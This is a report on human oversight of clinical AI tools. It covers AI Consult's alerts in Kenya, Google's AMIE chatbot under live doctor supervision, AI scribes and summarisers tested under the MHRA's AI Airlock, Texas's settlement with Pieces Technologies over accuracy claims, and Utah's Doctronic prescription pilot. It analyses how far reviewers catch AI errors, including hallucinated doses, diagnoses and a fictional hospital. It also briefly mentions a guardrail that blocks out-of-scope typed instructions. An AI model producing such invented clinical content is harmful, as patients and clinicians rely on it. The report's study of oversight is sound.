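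An earlier review of AI Consult found a similar catch rate. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors assess 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when officers still had to press a button to get advice. The doctors found potentially harmful advice in 115. Officers disregarded it in 48 cases (42%), adopted part of it in 42 and adopted all of it in 25. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had come to harm as a result.

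That review concluded, more alarmingly, that the officers had acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. But the two percentages measure different things. Harmful advice counted as adopted if any of it appeared in the final notes, whereas beneficial advice counted only if it reduced a risk in the officer's original notes. Many of the cases rated most serious were also omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already chosen, so an officer could "adopt" the advice without changing anything.

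The trial used the same measure for safe and unsafe advice, and the result reversed the pattern in the earlier comparison. Officers at least partly followed 78% of safe alerts and 60% of unsafe ones. Their judgement was better than the earlier comparison suggests, but they still acted on most of the unsafe advice. Experiments that deliberately include wrong chatbot advice can measure such judgement more precisely.

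#### Turning down good advice

Officers ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. They rejected 206 safe alerts and followed another 532 only in part. The panel judged their choice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. It found only 18 of all 232 rejections justified, so it found at least 188 of the 206 rejections of safe alerts unjustified.

On a simple count of errors, the officers did worse than they would have by following every alert. This count treats partly following an alert as following it and excludes the 40 neutral alerts. The officers made 231 errors in 960 cases, by following 25 unsafe alerts and rejecting 206 safe ones. Following every alert would have led to 42 errors.

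This count is unfair to the officers because advice can be safe and appropriate without being necessary. In the 2025 study, doctors found no treatment error in 32% of the visits whose last treatment check was red. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest are rarely wrong. One officer complained to Korom and colleagues that prescribing injections triggered red alerts, even after the officer had recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Other officers used to write their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, when the prescription was harder to change.

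The panel may also have used "justified" to mean little more than "followed good advice". It approved 180 of the 195 decisions to follow an alert fully, and exactly 180 of those 195 alerts were safe. If so, the figure of 716 mostly reflects how often officers did not follow advice in full and is weak evidence about their reasons.

The comparison with perfect obedience also leaves out what would have happened without the tool. Officers acted at least partly on 712 safe alerts and 25 unsafe ones, a ratio of about 28 to 1. The red alerts would therefore do more harm than good only if the average harm from following an unsafe one were more than about 28 times the average benefit of following a safe one. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer ones to be safer.

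The number of unsafe alerts could still be large. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, and at the end of the 2025 study about 35% of visits handled by officers with the tool began with a red alert. If 35% of all visits had one such alert and 4.2% of the alerts were unsafe, officers would see about 5,900 unsafe alerts a year and follow about 3,500 of them at least partly.

#### Errors that set off no alert

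When AI Consult misses a problem, the officer may see a green tick, and the review of red alerts did not cover those cases. The 2025 study suggests that such misses are common. Doctors found diagnostic errors in 21% of visits whose last diagnosis check was green, and treatment errors in 34% of visits whose last treatment check was green. Some of these findings may reflect disagreements among doctors about good care. But three of the safety reports concerned patients for whom the software had failed to suggest a safer course, including one who received a drug that is unsuitable in early pregnancy. To catch such an error, an officer has to question their own plan when the software has given no warning.

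Agweyu and colleagues have not reported what happened to the 25 patients whose officers followed unsafe alerts. They plan to release anonymised notes, AI advice and patient outcomes by mid-2027, which may allow other researchers to find out.

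## A diagnostic chatbot under live supervision: the AMIE study in Boston

Patients talked to the AI themselves in a completed study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, whereas Penda's patients never saw AI Consult's advice. Before an urgent primary care appointment, the Boston patients typed answers to questions from AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a chatbot that Google built on its Gemini models. AMIE then suggested what might be wrong with them. A doctor watched each conversation live and could stop it, but no doctor did so in 100 completed conversations.

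### Who watched, and who treated the patient

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* that the study ran from April to November 2025 at the hospital's primary care practice. Each patient had a single complaint that clinic staff had already decided did not need emergency care. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone seeking help with mental health.

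Up to five days before the appointment, the patient logged in from a computer and shared the screen over a video call with one of seven supervising doctors, who then switched off their own camera and microphone. AMIE asked about symptoms and medical history, summarised its understanding so that the patient could correct it, and listed possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. If the patient asked, it also suggested next steps for the clinician to consider. Supervisors had instructions to interrupt in four situations:

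- there was an immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else;
- the patient showed significant emotional distress related to the chat;
- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm;
- the patient asked to end the session.

When the chat ended, the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes. Before the appointment, research staff sent the transcript and an automatic summary to a different doctor or a nurse practitioner, who saw the patient and made all the decisions about tests and treatment.

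AMIE's suggestions therefore had to get past two clinicians before they could affect treatment, but the patient read them at the same time as the first clinician. A mistake could have worried patients, or reassured them enough to stay at home, before anyone corrected it.

Of the 114 patients who started the chat, 100 completed it. Seven did not finish because of technical problems on their side or departures from the study protocol, and five because the system failed. The other two had concerns that the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health, although their charts gave a different reason for the visit. Such patients would also use a chatbot in ordinary practice.

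Two of the 100 patients did not attend their appointments. One was outside Massachusetts, so the law did not allow her video appointment, and the other's symptoms had gone. Both saw their clinicians later and had come to no harm. That left 98 patients for the analysis.

### Errors that did not stop a chat

The March 2026 version of the paper describes three times when a supervisor spoke up without stopping the chat. One supervisor asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that the date of the patient's past surgery was in the future.

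The version the *Lancet* published in October has a higher count. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one hallucination (a made-up statement) and clinical clarifications in five conversations. If the hallucination was in a different conversation from those five, supervisors corrected or added to six of the 98. The true number may be higher, because the form supervisors filled in afterwards covered safety interruptions but not smaller corrections.

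A treating clinician thought that AMIE had made one patient more anxious by including lymphoma, a blood cancer, among the possible diagnoses. Libnanews' *AMIE* links this case to the only "somewhat harmful" rating from a clinician. Naming lymphoma may have been medically reasonable, so a check for factual errors would not necessarily have prevented the harm. Emotional distress was one of the grounds for stopping a chat, but a supervisor who sees only a shared screen and typed replies can easily miss it. Portfolio's *Meglepő klinikai vizsgálat* (2026) reports that supervisors added explanations in some chats, for example when AMIE raised the possibility of cancer.

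A few other shortcomings emerged only when doctors read the transcripts later. They gave AMIE unfavourable marks for its questions about past illnesses in two cases, family history in four and medication in one.

### What zero stops in 100 conversations can show

With zero stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no stops in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5%, the usual statistical cutoff, when *p* is higher than about 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

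| True rate of stops | Chance of no stops in 100 conversations |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

The result makes a stop rate of 5% very unlikely but is consistent with a rate of 1%. The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study. If all of those patients had used AMIE, a rate of 3% would have meant about 44 stops. The researchers would need about 3,000 conversations without a stop to bring the upper limit down to one in 1,000.

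The 100 conversations also came from two versions of AMIE. After the first 50, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were taking too long. They expected little loss of quality. But if the versions did differ in safety, they need separate estimates, each based on only about 50 conversations and with an upper limit of about 6%.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of stops. The rate of dangerous conversations could be higher, because supervisors stop a conversation only if they recognise the danger. If they would recognise it only half the time, up to 6% of conversations could be dangerous and the result would still be plausible. The researchers did not measure how often supervisors recognised danger. To do that, they would have had to plant errors in some chats or have other doctors search every transcript for missed errors.

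Brodeur and colleagues conclude that AMIE can be safe for most urgent primary care complaints, but their evidence is narrower than that. Clinic staff had already directed emergencies elsewhere, and none of the patients needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE recognises a patient who does. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have discouraged them from challenging AMIE with claims they had read online.

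### Diagnoses checked against the chart

Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's medical record and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of them then compared it with AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses, and counted a very close suggestion as a match even if it was not exact.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases (90%). The final diagnosis was among the top three in 73 cases and ranked first in 55 (56%).

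The reference standard was also weaker for some patients than for others. A scan, blood test or other test had confirmed the diagnosis in 46 cases. In the other 52, a clinician made the final diagnosis without a confirming test, often because the complaint went away by itself. Some of those clinicians had read AMIE's list first, so it may have influenced the diagnosis that the researchers later used to mark AMIE. AMIE did slightly better in this group, but the difference could be due to chance.

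In the remaining ten cases, AMIE's list did not include the final diagnosis, and none of the three remarks described in March supplied it either. The supervisors may not be at fault, because the diagnosis may have depended on a physical examination or on tests that nobody had done yet. But these errors matter most in a diagnostic tool, and a rule for stopping dangerous chats is poorly suited to catching them, because a plausible but incomplete list causes no alarm at the time.

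The treating clinician had a better chance of noticing, with the patient in the room and access to the full record. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, but in 16 of those they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. A clinician is therefore known to have read AMIE's output in 44 visits. If incomplete lists were as common in these visits as in the rest, only four or five of the 44 would have had one, which is too few to show how well clinicians cope with a misleading list.

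#### What clinicians thought of it

Clinicians said AMIE's output helped them prepare in 33 of the 44 visits and had probably or definitely changed what they did in 25. They called it somewhat unhelpful in four. In interviews, they compared the transcripts to the work of a third-year medical student and said they could spend more of the visit checking information and less collecting it.

Clinicians who found AMIE useful may have been more likely to read the transcript and return the survey, so the 75% probably overstates its usefulness. The 25 changes could have been for better or worse. Reading a list of diagnoses before meeting the patient might remind a clinician of one they would have overlooked, but it might also fix their attention on the wrong one, as some supervisors warned. Paige Prostate's design reduces this danger by making pathologists commit to a diagnosis first.

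The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved visits or patients' health. Portfolio reports that Google has since started a nationwide US trial comparing visits with and without the chatbot, but Báo Mới's *Thử nghiệm chatbot AI hỗ trợ bác sĩ* describes the trial as not yet started.

#### Management plans that nobody saw

AMIE also wrote a plan for each patient's tests, treatment and follow-up. The researchers didn't show these plans to patients or clinicians and used them only to compare AMIE with the clinicians. In each case, three doctors from a panel of eight rated AMIE's plan and the clinician's plan without being told which was which.

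AMIE's plans and the clinicians' plans did not differ significantly in appropriateness or safety, and their lists of diagnoses did not differ significantly in quality. The clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. The study was not designed to prove that the two were equally good, and a modest difference in safety could easily go undetected in a sample of 98.

The comparison favoured the clinicians, who could examine the patient and look up the medical record. Many had also read AMIE's transcript. AMIE had only the chat, which Brodeur and colleagues suggest led it to cover more possibilities and therefore propose more tests.

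The raters could also partly tell the plans apart. When they guessed which plan was AMIE's, they were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Brodeur and colleagues report that raters guessed in 84% of cases and describe a success rate of "only 59%", but that figure includes the cases in which raters did not guess. All eight raters were co-authors of the paper, and Google's parent company paid for the study, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Any bias for or against AMIE could therefore have affected the ratings.

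Nobody treating the patients saw these plans, so the comparison measures the AI's quality but doesn't show whether a clinician would have rejected an impractical plan or ordered the unnecessary tests.

### The cost of a doctor for every conversation

Live supervision takes a doctor's time for the whole chat, as well as for helping the patient log in and talking afterwards. Supervisors said that many patients needed help with the set-up and that older patients often took a long time.

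If each conversation takes half an hour of a doctor's time, supervising the 98 patients would take 49 hours, or eight to ten hours for each conversation that a supervisor corrected or clarified. Supervising all 1,452 urgent visits would take 726 hours, and supervising the 3,000 conversations needed to bring the upper limit down to one in 1,000 would take 1,500 hours. In ordinary care, live supervision may not save any of the doctor's time, because the doctor could take the medical history instead of watching.

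The arrangement makes more sense as a temporary safeguard while researchers learn how a new system behaves with real patients. Brodeur and colleagues concede that it is resource-intensive but say that it can serve as a "gold standard" for oversight. It is the fastest form of review, but it is unknown whether it is also the most accurate. Supervisors said they mostly observed conversations that proceeded without their help. Attention tends to drift during that kind of work, although the seven supervisors watched an average of only about 14 of the 100 conversations each.

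Supervision also limited who could take part, because patients needed a laptop or desktop computer to share their screen. This excluded those who had only a phone and probably made the group younger.

Supervision of other chatbots is less demanding. For example, a doctor must rate each reply from Mo, a chatbot made by Alan Health, within 15 minutes. This lets one doctor cover several conversations, but a patient may act on a bad reply before the doctor rates it.

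### Guardrailed AMIE: review after the conversation

Google had already tested a version of AMIE that does not need a doctor to watch the conversation. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a simulated study of this version, called "guardrailed AMIE", in which actors played the patients. Guardrailed AMIE takes the medical history but gives the patient no individual medical advice. It then drafts a message to the patient and a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A primary care doctor reviews the drafts on a screen called the "clinician cockpit" and decides what to approve.

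Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* gives a legal reason for the design. Giving individual patients diagnoses and treatment plans is a regulated activity, so a licensed professional must approve them before the patient hears them. In Boston, AMIE told patients directly about possible diagnoses, but presented them tentatively, as topics to discuss at the appointment.

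Compared with live supervision, review afterwards lets the doctor work through cases at a convenient time, and an error in the diagnosis or plan can't reach the patient unless the doctor approves it. But the doctor can't get the answer to a question AMIE didn't ask unless someone contacts the patient again. In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, doctors also do their review after the AI's exchange with the patient.

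The researchers compared guardrailed AMIE with two groups of clinicians who worked under the same restrictions. One group was nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and the other was primary care doctors with less than five years of independent practice. Brodeur and colleagues report that AMIE outperformed both groups at taking histories and at proposing diagnoses and plans for the reviewing doctor. The restrictions put the clinicians at a disadvantage, because they normally give advice while talking to patients.

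Better drafts give the reviewing doctor fewer errors to catch, but draft quality doesn't measure how many of the remaining errors the doctor catches. Measuring that requires independent raters to score each plan before and after the doctor edits it. Counting the edits would not be enough, just as DERM's overturn rate was not enough.

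## AI-written notes and summaries: a finished British test programme and a settled Texas case

Clinicians who use AI to write their paperwork have to review its drafts many times a day. A scribe program listens to a consultation and drafts the note. A summariser condenses documents already in the patient's record, for example into the discharge summary a hospital sends to the family doctor when a patient goes home. The clinician has to read, correct and sign each draft. Colleagues who never met the patient may then rely on it, so an error the clinician misses can affect care months later.

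Two closed cases concern AI software that writes clinical notes and summaries. The MHRA finished the second phase of its AI Airlock test programme in 2026, and the attorney general of Texas settled with the company Pieces Technologies in 2024. Both cases centre on figures for how often the software is wrong, and neither includes a figure for the share of errors caught by clinicians who use the drafts.

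### From conversation to signed note

TORTUS is a British AI scribe that clinicians use in general practice, hospitals and emergency care. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the software transcribes the recorded conversation, and a large language model drafts a note from the transcript and anything the clinician has typed into a separate box. A second program, called the Shell, compares each piece of the draft with those two sources and removes or rewrites whatever they don't support. The clinician must review the result before adding it to the patient's record.

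Some mistakes make a note look more precise than what the patient said. In an example from TORTUS's *Hardening The Shell*, a patient mentions taking paracetamol "when needed" for headaches, and the draft records 500 mg twice a day. A clinician who skims the note may well accept the dose, and a colleague might later adjust the patient's treatment based on it.

Summarisers work from documents instead of speech. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study in which GPT-4o-mini drafted discharge summaries from the electronic record for half of 1,294 hospital stays. A clinician was meant to review and edit each draft before signing it.

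In a smaller study of such drafts, physicians used the AI's text in 57% of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). They gave detailed safety feedback on 100 unedited drafts. TechTarget reports that they found omissions in 25% of these, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, and saw no potential for harm in 88%. They rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators concluded that it posed no risk.

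The physicians found errors, but these results do not show what share of all errors they caught. The physicians responsible for catching errors were also the ones who reported them, so a draft with an error they missed counted as accurate. The true error rates could therefore be higher than 25%, 20% and 2%, especially for omissions.

Studies estimate that notes written by people contain at least one error and four omissions on average, so a flawed AI draft may still be better than the note it replaces.

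### What the AI Airlock was for

A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting in which a regulator and companies try out new products against the existing rules, partly to find out where those rules are unclear. The AI Airlock held workshops on invented scenarios and let some companies test their software on prepared data or on data from normal use. None of this testing could affect a patient's care. The companies ran the tests and wrote up the results themselves, while the MHRA advised on the design and drew its own conclusions.

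Phase 2 formally ended in March 2026, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Some companies were still analysing their results in April and May, which may be why the MHRA's *AI Airlock* web page gives May as the end date. The agency launched a third phase on 6 October 2026 to focus on monitoring products after sale and overseeing them throughout their life.

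### What TORTUS measured

TORTUS tested its safeguards on real consultations in "shadow" mode, processing each one both with and without them, without changing what the clinician saw. To protect patients' privacy, nobody at the company read the notes, and software did all the scoring.

The first measure was precision. The software divided each note into chunks and calculated the share supported by the transcript or the clinician's typed text. A precision of 0.989 means that about 1 chunk in 90 had no support.

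The second measure was drift, TORTUS's term for a note with at least one unsupported chunk that could influence a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. Another language model, GPT-5.2, flagged the chunks that could do so. Drift matters to the regulator because TORTUS is a class I device, the lowest-risk class, and its stated purpose is documentation. A product intended to guide clinical decisions may belong in a higher class.

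| Safeguards in real use | Precision | Notes with drift | Chunks with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.970 | 39% | 2.9% |
| Context Guardrail only | 0.971 | 30% | 2.8% |
| Shell only | 0.990 | 17% | 1.1% |
| Both | 0.989 | 20% | 1.2–1.3% |

The Context Guardrail blocks typed instructions that would take the software beyond its purpose, such as a request for a treatment plan. It helped in simulated consultations, where the company had planted such instructions, but had no significant effect in real ones, because users rarely typed them. The Shell therefore accounts for most or all of the drop from 39% to 20%.

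Precision can be almost 99% while a fifth of notes contain drift, because a note has many chunks and is counted if any one of them drifts. If errors occur at random and a note has about 17 chunks, a drift rate of 2.9% per chunk would affect 39% of notes, and a rate of 1.3% would affect 20%. Even with both safeguards on, a clinician who signs 25 notes a day would see about five drafts with drift.

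#### How serious were the errors?

Many of these errors would probably do no harm. In one example, a draft recorded that the clinician had told the patient to seek help if their breathing got worse, although nobody had said this. In the simulated consultations with both safeguards on, drift affected a diagnosis in only 0.3% of notes and a prescription in 1%. TORTUS reports other kinds of drift in 12% of notes but drift of any kind in 10%, so this breakdown is only approximate.

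GPT-5.2 may also have been too strict. With no safeguards, 3.0% of chunks in the real notes were unsupported (in a sample of 1,745) and 2.9% counted as drift (in a sample of 580). Although the samples differ, the similar rates suggest that the model classed almost any unsupported statement as one that could affect care. The MHRA concluded from another project in the programme that one language model's judgement of another is not enough assurance by itself.

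In other ways, the scores are too generous. Both measures are calculated as if the transcript were correct, so if the software transcribes a drug's name wrongly, a note that repeats the error still counts as supported. Precision also doesn't account for anything the draft leaves out.

The tests covered the drafts but not the clinicians' corrections. TORTUS concedes that detecting invented content currently depends largely on the user's compulsory review. To measure how well that review works, researchers would have to compare the faulty drafts with the notes that clinicians signed. No outside body checks how TORTUS monitors its product, because it is a class I device, which manufacturers certify themselves.

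### What workshop participants said about fading review

The MHRA's warning that clinicians may check less carefully over a product's life is plausible but rests on what people said in workshops. Nobody in phase 2 compared how carefully clinicians read drafts at first and months later.

The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records what regulators, clinicians, researchers and companies said on 11 February 2026 about Safe Summarisation, NHS England's tool for summarising patient records. Clinicians can edit its summaries, add information and rate their quality. Participants expected clinicians to read the summaries less thoroughly as they came to trust the tool, and blamed workload and system design more than individual carelessness. They wanted manufacturers to design software that encourages real review, not just put a person nominally in the loop.

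The team tested Safe Summarisation on synthetic data, so the test could not have shown such a decline. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* confirms that the work involved no patient data.

If participants are right, better software could make patients no safer. Suppose 390 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, as in TORTUS's results without safeguards, and clinicians correct 80% of them, leaving 78 faulty notes. If safeguards cut the faulty drafts to 200 but clinicians relax and correct only 60%, 80 faulty notes remain. These correction rates are invented, but a fall of that size would cancel the benefit of the safeguards.

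#### Cutting review on purpose

DeepX Health makes Dermosight, which helps assess suspicious skin lesions in pharmacies. A clinician confirms its outputs, and the company explored whether it could reduce this confirmation in stages under a predetermined change control plan. In such a plan, a manufacturer and its assessor agree in advance on future changes and the evidence for each one, so the manufacturer can make those changes without a full reassessment.

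The NHS has already let hospitals drop the dermatologist's second read for most DERM patients. But workshop participants thought that reducing oversight was likely to be a "significant" change, which normally requires reassessment, and that no change raising a product's risk class should go through such a plan. The MHRA also warns that removing a clinician's confirmation can alter a product's risks and classification even if the software stays the same.

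DeepX took part only in simulations, so phase 2 produced no evidence on whether staged cuts would be safe. British law had no provision for these plans at the time. Draft regulations published in 2026 would allow them only for products that an outside body assesses, which excludes class I devices.

#### Review time and depth of editing

Participants suggested that clinicians' review may be becoming less careful if they spend less time on each draft or change less of it. A computer can easily record both.

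Neither is easy to interpret, because better drafts would have the same effect as careless reading. Participants recognised that many other things influence clinicians' behaviour.

The signals would be more useful alongside independent checks of a sample of drafts. If clinicians edit drafts less but the drafts contain as many errors as before, the clinicians are probably missing more of them. Review time can also reveal extreme cases, such as a clinician who signs a page-long note after two seconds. But measuring the catch rate directly requires known errors, like those in a simulation with faulty draft messages to patients.

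The MHRA recommends that manufacturers monitor whether review remains meaningful and suggests they consider behavioural signals of this kind. It has not set a minimum review time or catch rate. The report also proposes that the agency publish guidance on how to demonstrate meaningful oversight and tell when it has weakened.

The agency's expert committee also discussed how accurate a scribe needs to be. Some members wanted automated transcription to make fewer than 1 error in 100. Clinicians admitted that they couldn't guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own transcription. The committee discussed combining the frequency of errors with their severity, which makes sense because one invented drug dose can matter more than a dozen misplaced details.

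### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA launched the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on a new framework. The commission (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, drawing on a call for evidence, public discussions and meetings with professionals and industry. They include staged authorisation and continuous monitoring. The commission also warned that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for a system's errors without having had much power to prevent them.

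Continuous monitoring would address the workshop participants' concern only if it covered the reviewers as well as the software. A manufacturer could track its software's error rate accurately and still not notice that clinicians had stopped reading the drafts. The warning about liability resembles Toro-Tobon and colleagues' argument that clinician review shifts responsibility from developers to doctors.

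The recommendations are advice and do not bind anyone. The government has said that it will respond separately.

### Texas and Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment. D Magazine reports that the software condenses up to 6,000 pages into about 150 words and updates the summary every two minutes. A clinician can't approve every version at that pace, so any review has to happen when someone reads or uses the summary.

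Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) states that at least four major Texas hospitals had been sending Pieces patient data in real time. Paxton's office concluded that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

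The case was about advertising, which the state alleged had violated its law against deceptive trade practices. The two sides negotiated an "assurance of voluntary compliance". According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), they asked a district court to approve it in late August 2024, and the state gave up its claims over the accuracy figures in return. Paxton announced the settlement on 18 September.

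#### The terms

The agreement runs for five years. Pieces must explain what any accuracy figure in its advertising means and how it calculated the figure. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its claims. Pieces must also tell customers what kinds of data and models it used to train its products, what the products' known limitations are, and which uses could harm patients.

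Texas could have sought up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024), but the agreement includes no civil penalty. Pieces must answer the state's questions about compliance within 30 days. The company told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that the attorney general can end the agreement early once it has been in effect for a year.

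#### The human reviewer's part

In an earlier press release marking its millionth summary, Pieces Technologies claimed a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1% and listed "human-in-the-loop supervision" among the methods it used to achieve that rate. If people corrected some summaries before the company counted the errors, the rate measures the software and its reviewers together. A hospital would need to know whose review the company meant and whether that review would continue after purchase.

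The company's marketing also gave clinicians a reason to do less. Kelley Drye quotes its claim that the product summarises, charts and drafts notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". A doctor who believes severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 times has little reason to check a summary against the record.

Under the settlement, Pieces must ensure that hospital staff understand how far they should rely on its products. That could make staff more careful, but the published terms do not set a standard for staff review or require anyone to measure it.

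#### What the settlement left undecided

The settlement did not establish the software's true error rate. The attorney general called the advertised figures "likely inaccurate" but did not publish alternatives. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was correct. It also objected that the agreement does not address the safety of its products and that there is no evidence of a risk to the public.

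The case also didn't establish whether the summaries harmed any patients or how many errors clinicians caught. Harm depends on whether clinicians correct the mistakes, not just on whether the company advertises its accuracy truthfully.

### One error per 100,000 of what?

The advertised rate, as the attorney general quotes it, has no unit and could be per summary, sentence, fact or word. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, and the expected number of severe errors in them depends heavily on the unit. The table assumes that each summary has 150 words in 10 sentences.

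| Unit | Units in 5.4 million summaries | Severe errors at 1 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 5.4 million | 54 |
| Sentence | 54 million | 540 |
| Word | 810 million | 8,100 |

All three rows fit the same slogan, but the last has 150 times as many errors as the first. The unit also determines how much checking the claim requires. By the rule of three, a company would need to check about 300,000 units and find no severe errors to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. If the unit is a summary, that would take 10,000 hours at two minutes per summary. If the unit is a word, 2,000 summaries would contain enough words, though errors in neighbouring words are hardly independent.

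The definition of an error matters as much as the unit. The agreement describes a hallucination as an output that is incorrect or misleading, but the advertised rate counted only severe hallucinations, under Pieces' own classification. The company pointed out that the industry had no standard one. D Magazine left out the word "severe" and reported the company's earlier figure as the share of summaries with errors, so a reader would have thought that 99.9% of summaries had no mistakes.

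Other published rates are also hard to compare because they use different units. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* reports a hallucination rate of 1.47% across 12,999 clinician-checked sentences. The discharge study's 2% is a share of whole summaries. With both safeguards, TORTUS had 1.1% unsupported chunks and drift in 20% of notes. A hospital that ranked products by these numbers could easily choose the worse one. It would do better to compare how many patients' records contain an error that could change their care, before and after a clinician's review.

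### A false diabetes record in London

In London, a reviewer noticed that an AI summary was wrong, but the false summary still ended up in the patient's record. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that a healthy man in his mid-twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. The next day, a nurse taking his blood questioned the diagnosis, and he and the nurse looked through his notes.

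They found a summary by Annie, an Anima Health tool that processes incoming documents for general practices. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary instead described chest pain and probable heart disease, and listed type 2 diabetes and several drugs with doses. It gave the source as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, told Nolan that a staff member who summarises medical documents had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, but was then distracted and saved the original version instead. Noble called it a "one-off case of human error" and said that a person must review every document before the practice files it. It is unclear whether the summariser was a clinician.

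On that account, the reviewer recognised the error, so automation bias was not the cause. The reviewer would have passed a test that only involved pointing out mistakes, but the error still counts as missed because the correction never reached the record. A screen showing which version was about to enter the record might have prevented this.

Another NHS worker told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" if the AI produces completely inaccurate summaries. The official explanation put the blame on the person who had noticed the fault and included little about the software that had generated a nonexistent hospital. This is close to what the commission means by a liability sink. Anima Health did not respond to Nolan's questions.

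Nolan mentions no formal inquiry, and the practice's own explanation is not a formal end point, so this does not count as a closed case. The account also rests on Nolan's news report alone, though Nolan saw the medical records and an NHS representative confirmed the error.

#### Errors that patients found

Patients have since reported similar errors in notes written by AI scribes. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* covers findings by Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog. One note recorded that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

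A newspaper report on the same findings describes a woman whose AI-written summary said she had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that can lead to multiple sclerosis. The correct result was "null demyelination", meaning the scan had found none. She worked in the NHS and questioned the result, and the hospital corrected it.

These cases prove that some errors get past clinicians in ordinary use, but they don't show how often, because nobody knows how many faulty drafts clinicians corrected. They also leave out errors that patients didn't notice. The woman had the training to doubt her result, and the man in London found out about his false diagnosis only because it led to an appointment he didn't need.

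## Prescription renewals in Utah: an open pilot whose physician review is meant to end

In Utah, an AI system made by Doctronic decides whether to renew patients' prescriptions. In the first phase, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, much as a clinician checks an AI scribe's draft before signing it. The state's agreement with Doctronic sets out stages for reducing this check to a review of a sample of past cases. The pilot has no final result yet, so it isn't a closed case, but it is a useful contrast because the parties put these stages in writing before the first patient used the system.

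### A temporary exemption

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory relief programme. The office and an industry's regulator can jointly waive particular state rules for one company for a limited time. The office then uses the results to recommend whether the rules should change.

Doctronic's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "Draft" in the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, as long as the company follows its safety plan. The division also won't enforce certain conduct rules against a Doctronic physician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. This is hard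 to reconcile with the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (FAQ), which assures patients that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched". Patients keep their right to sue.

The agreement ran for 12 months, to October 2026. According to the FAQ, the office must decide on any continuation. Neither an extension nor the final report that Doctronic would have to submit within 30 days of the end appears to be public. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October. According to the most recent reports on its progress, it is in phase one, with a physician approving every renewal.

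### What the AI may renew

Patients first prove their identity and photograph a pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Otherwise it asks the patient whether the medicine still works and about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or escalates the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can ask a Doctronic physician about it.

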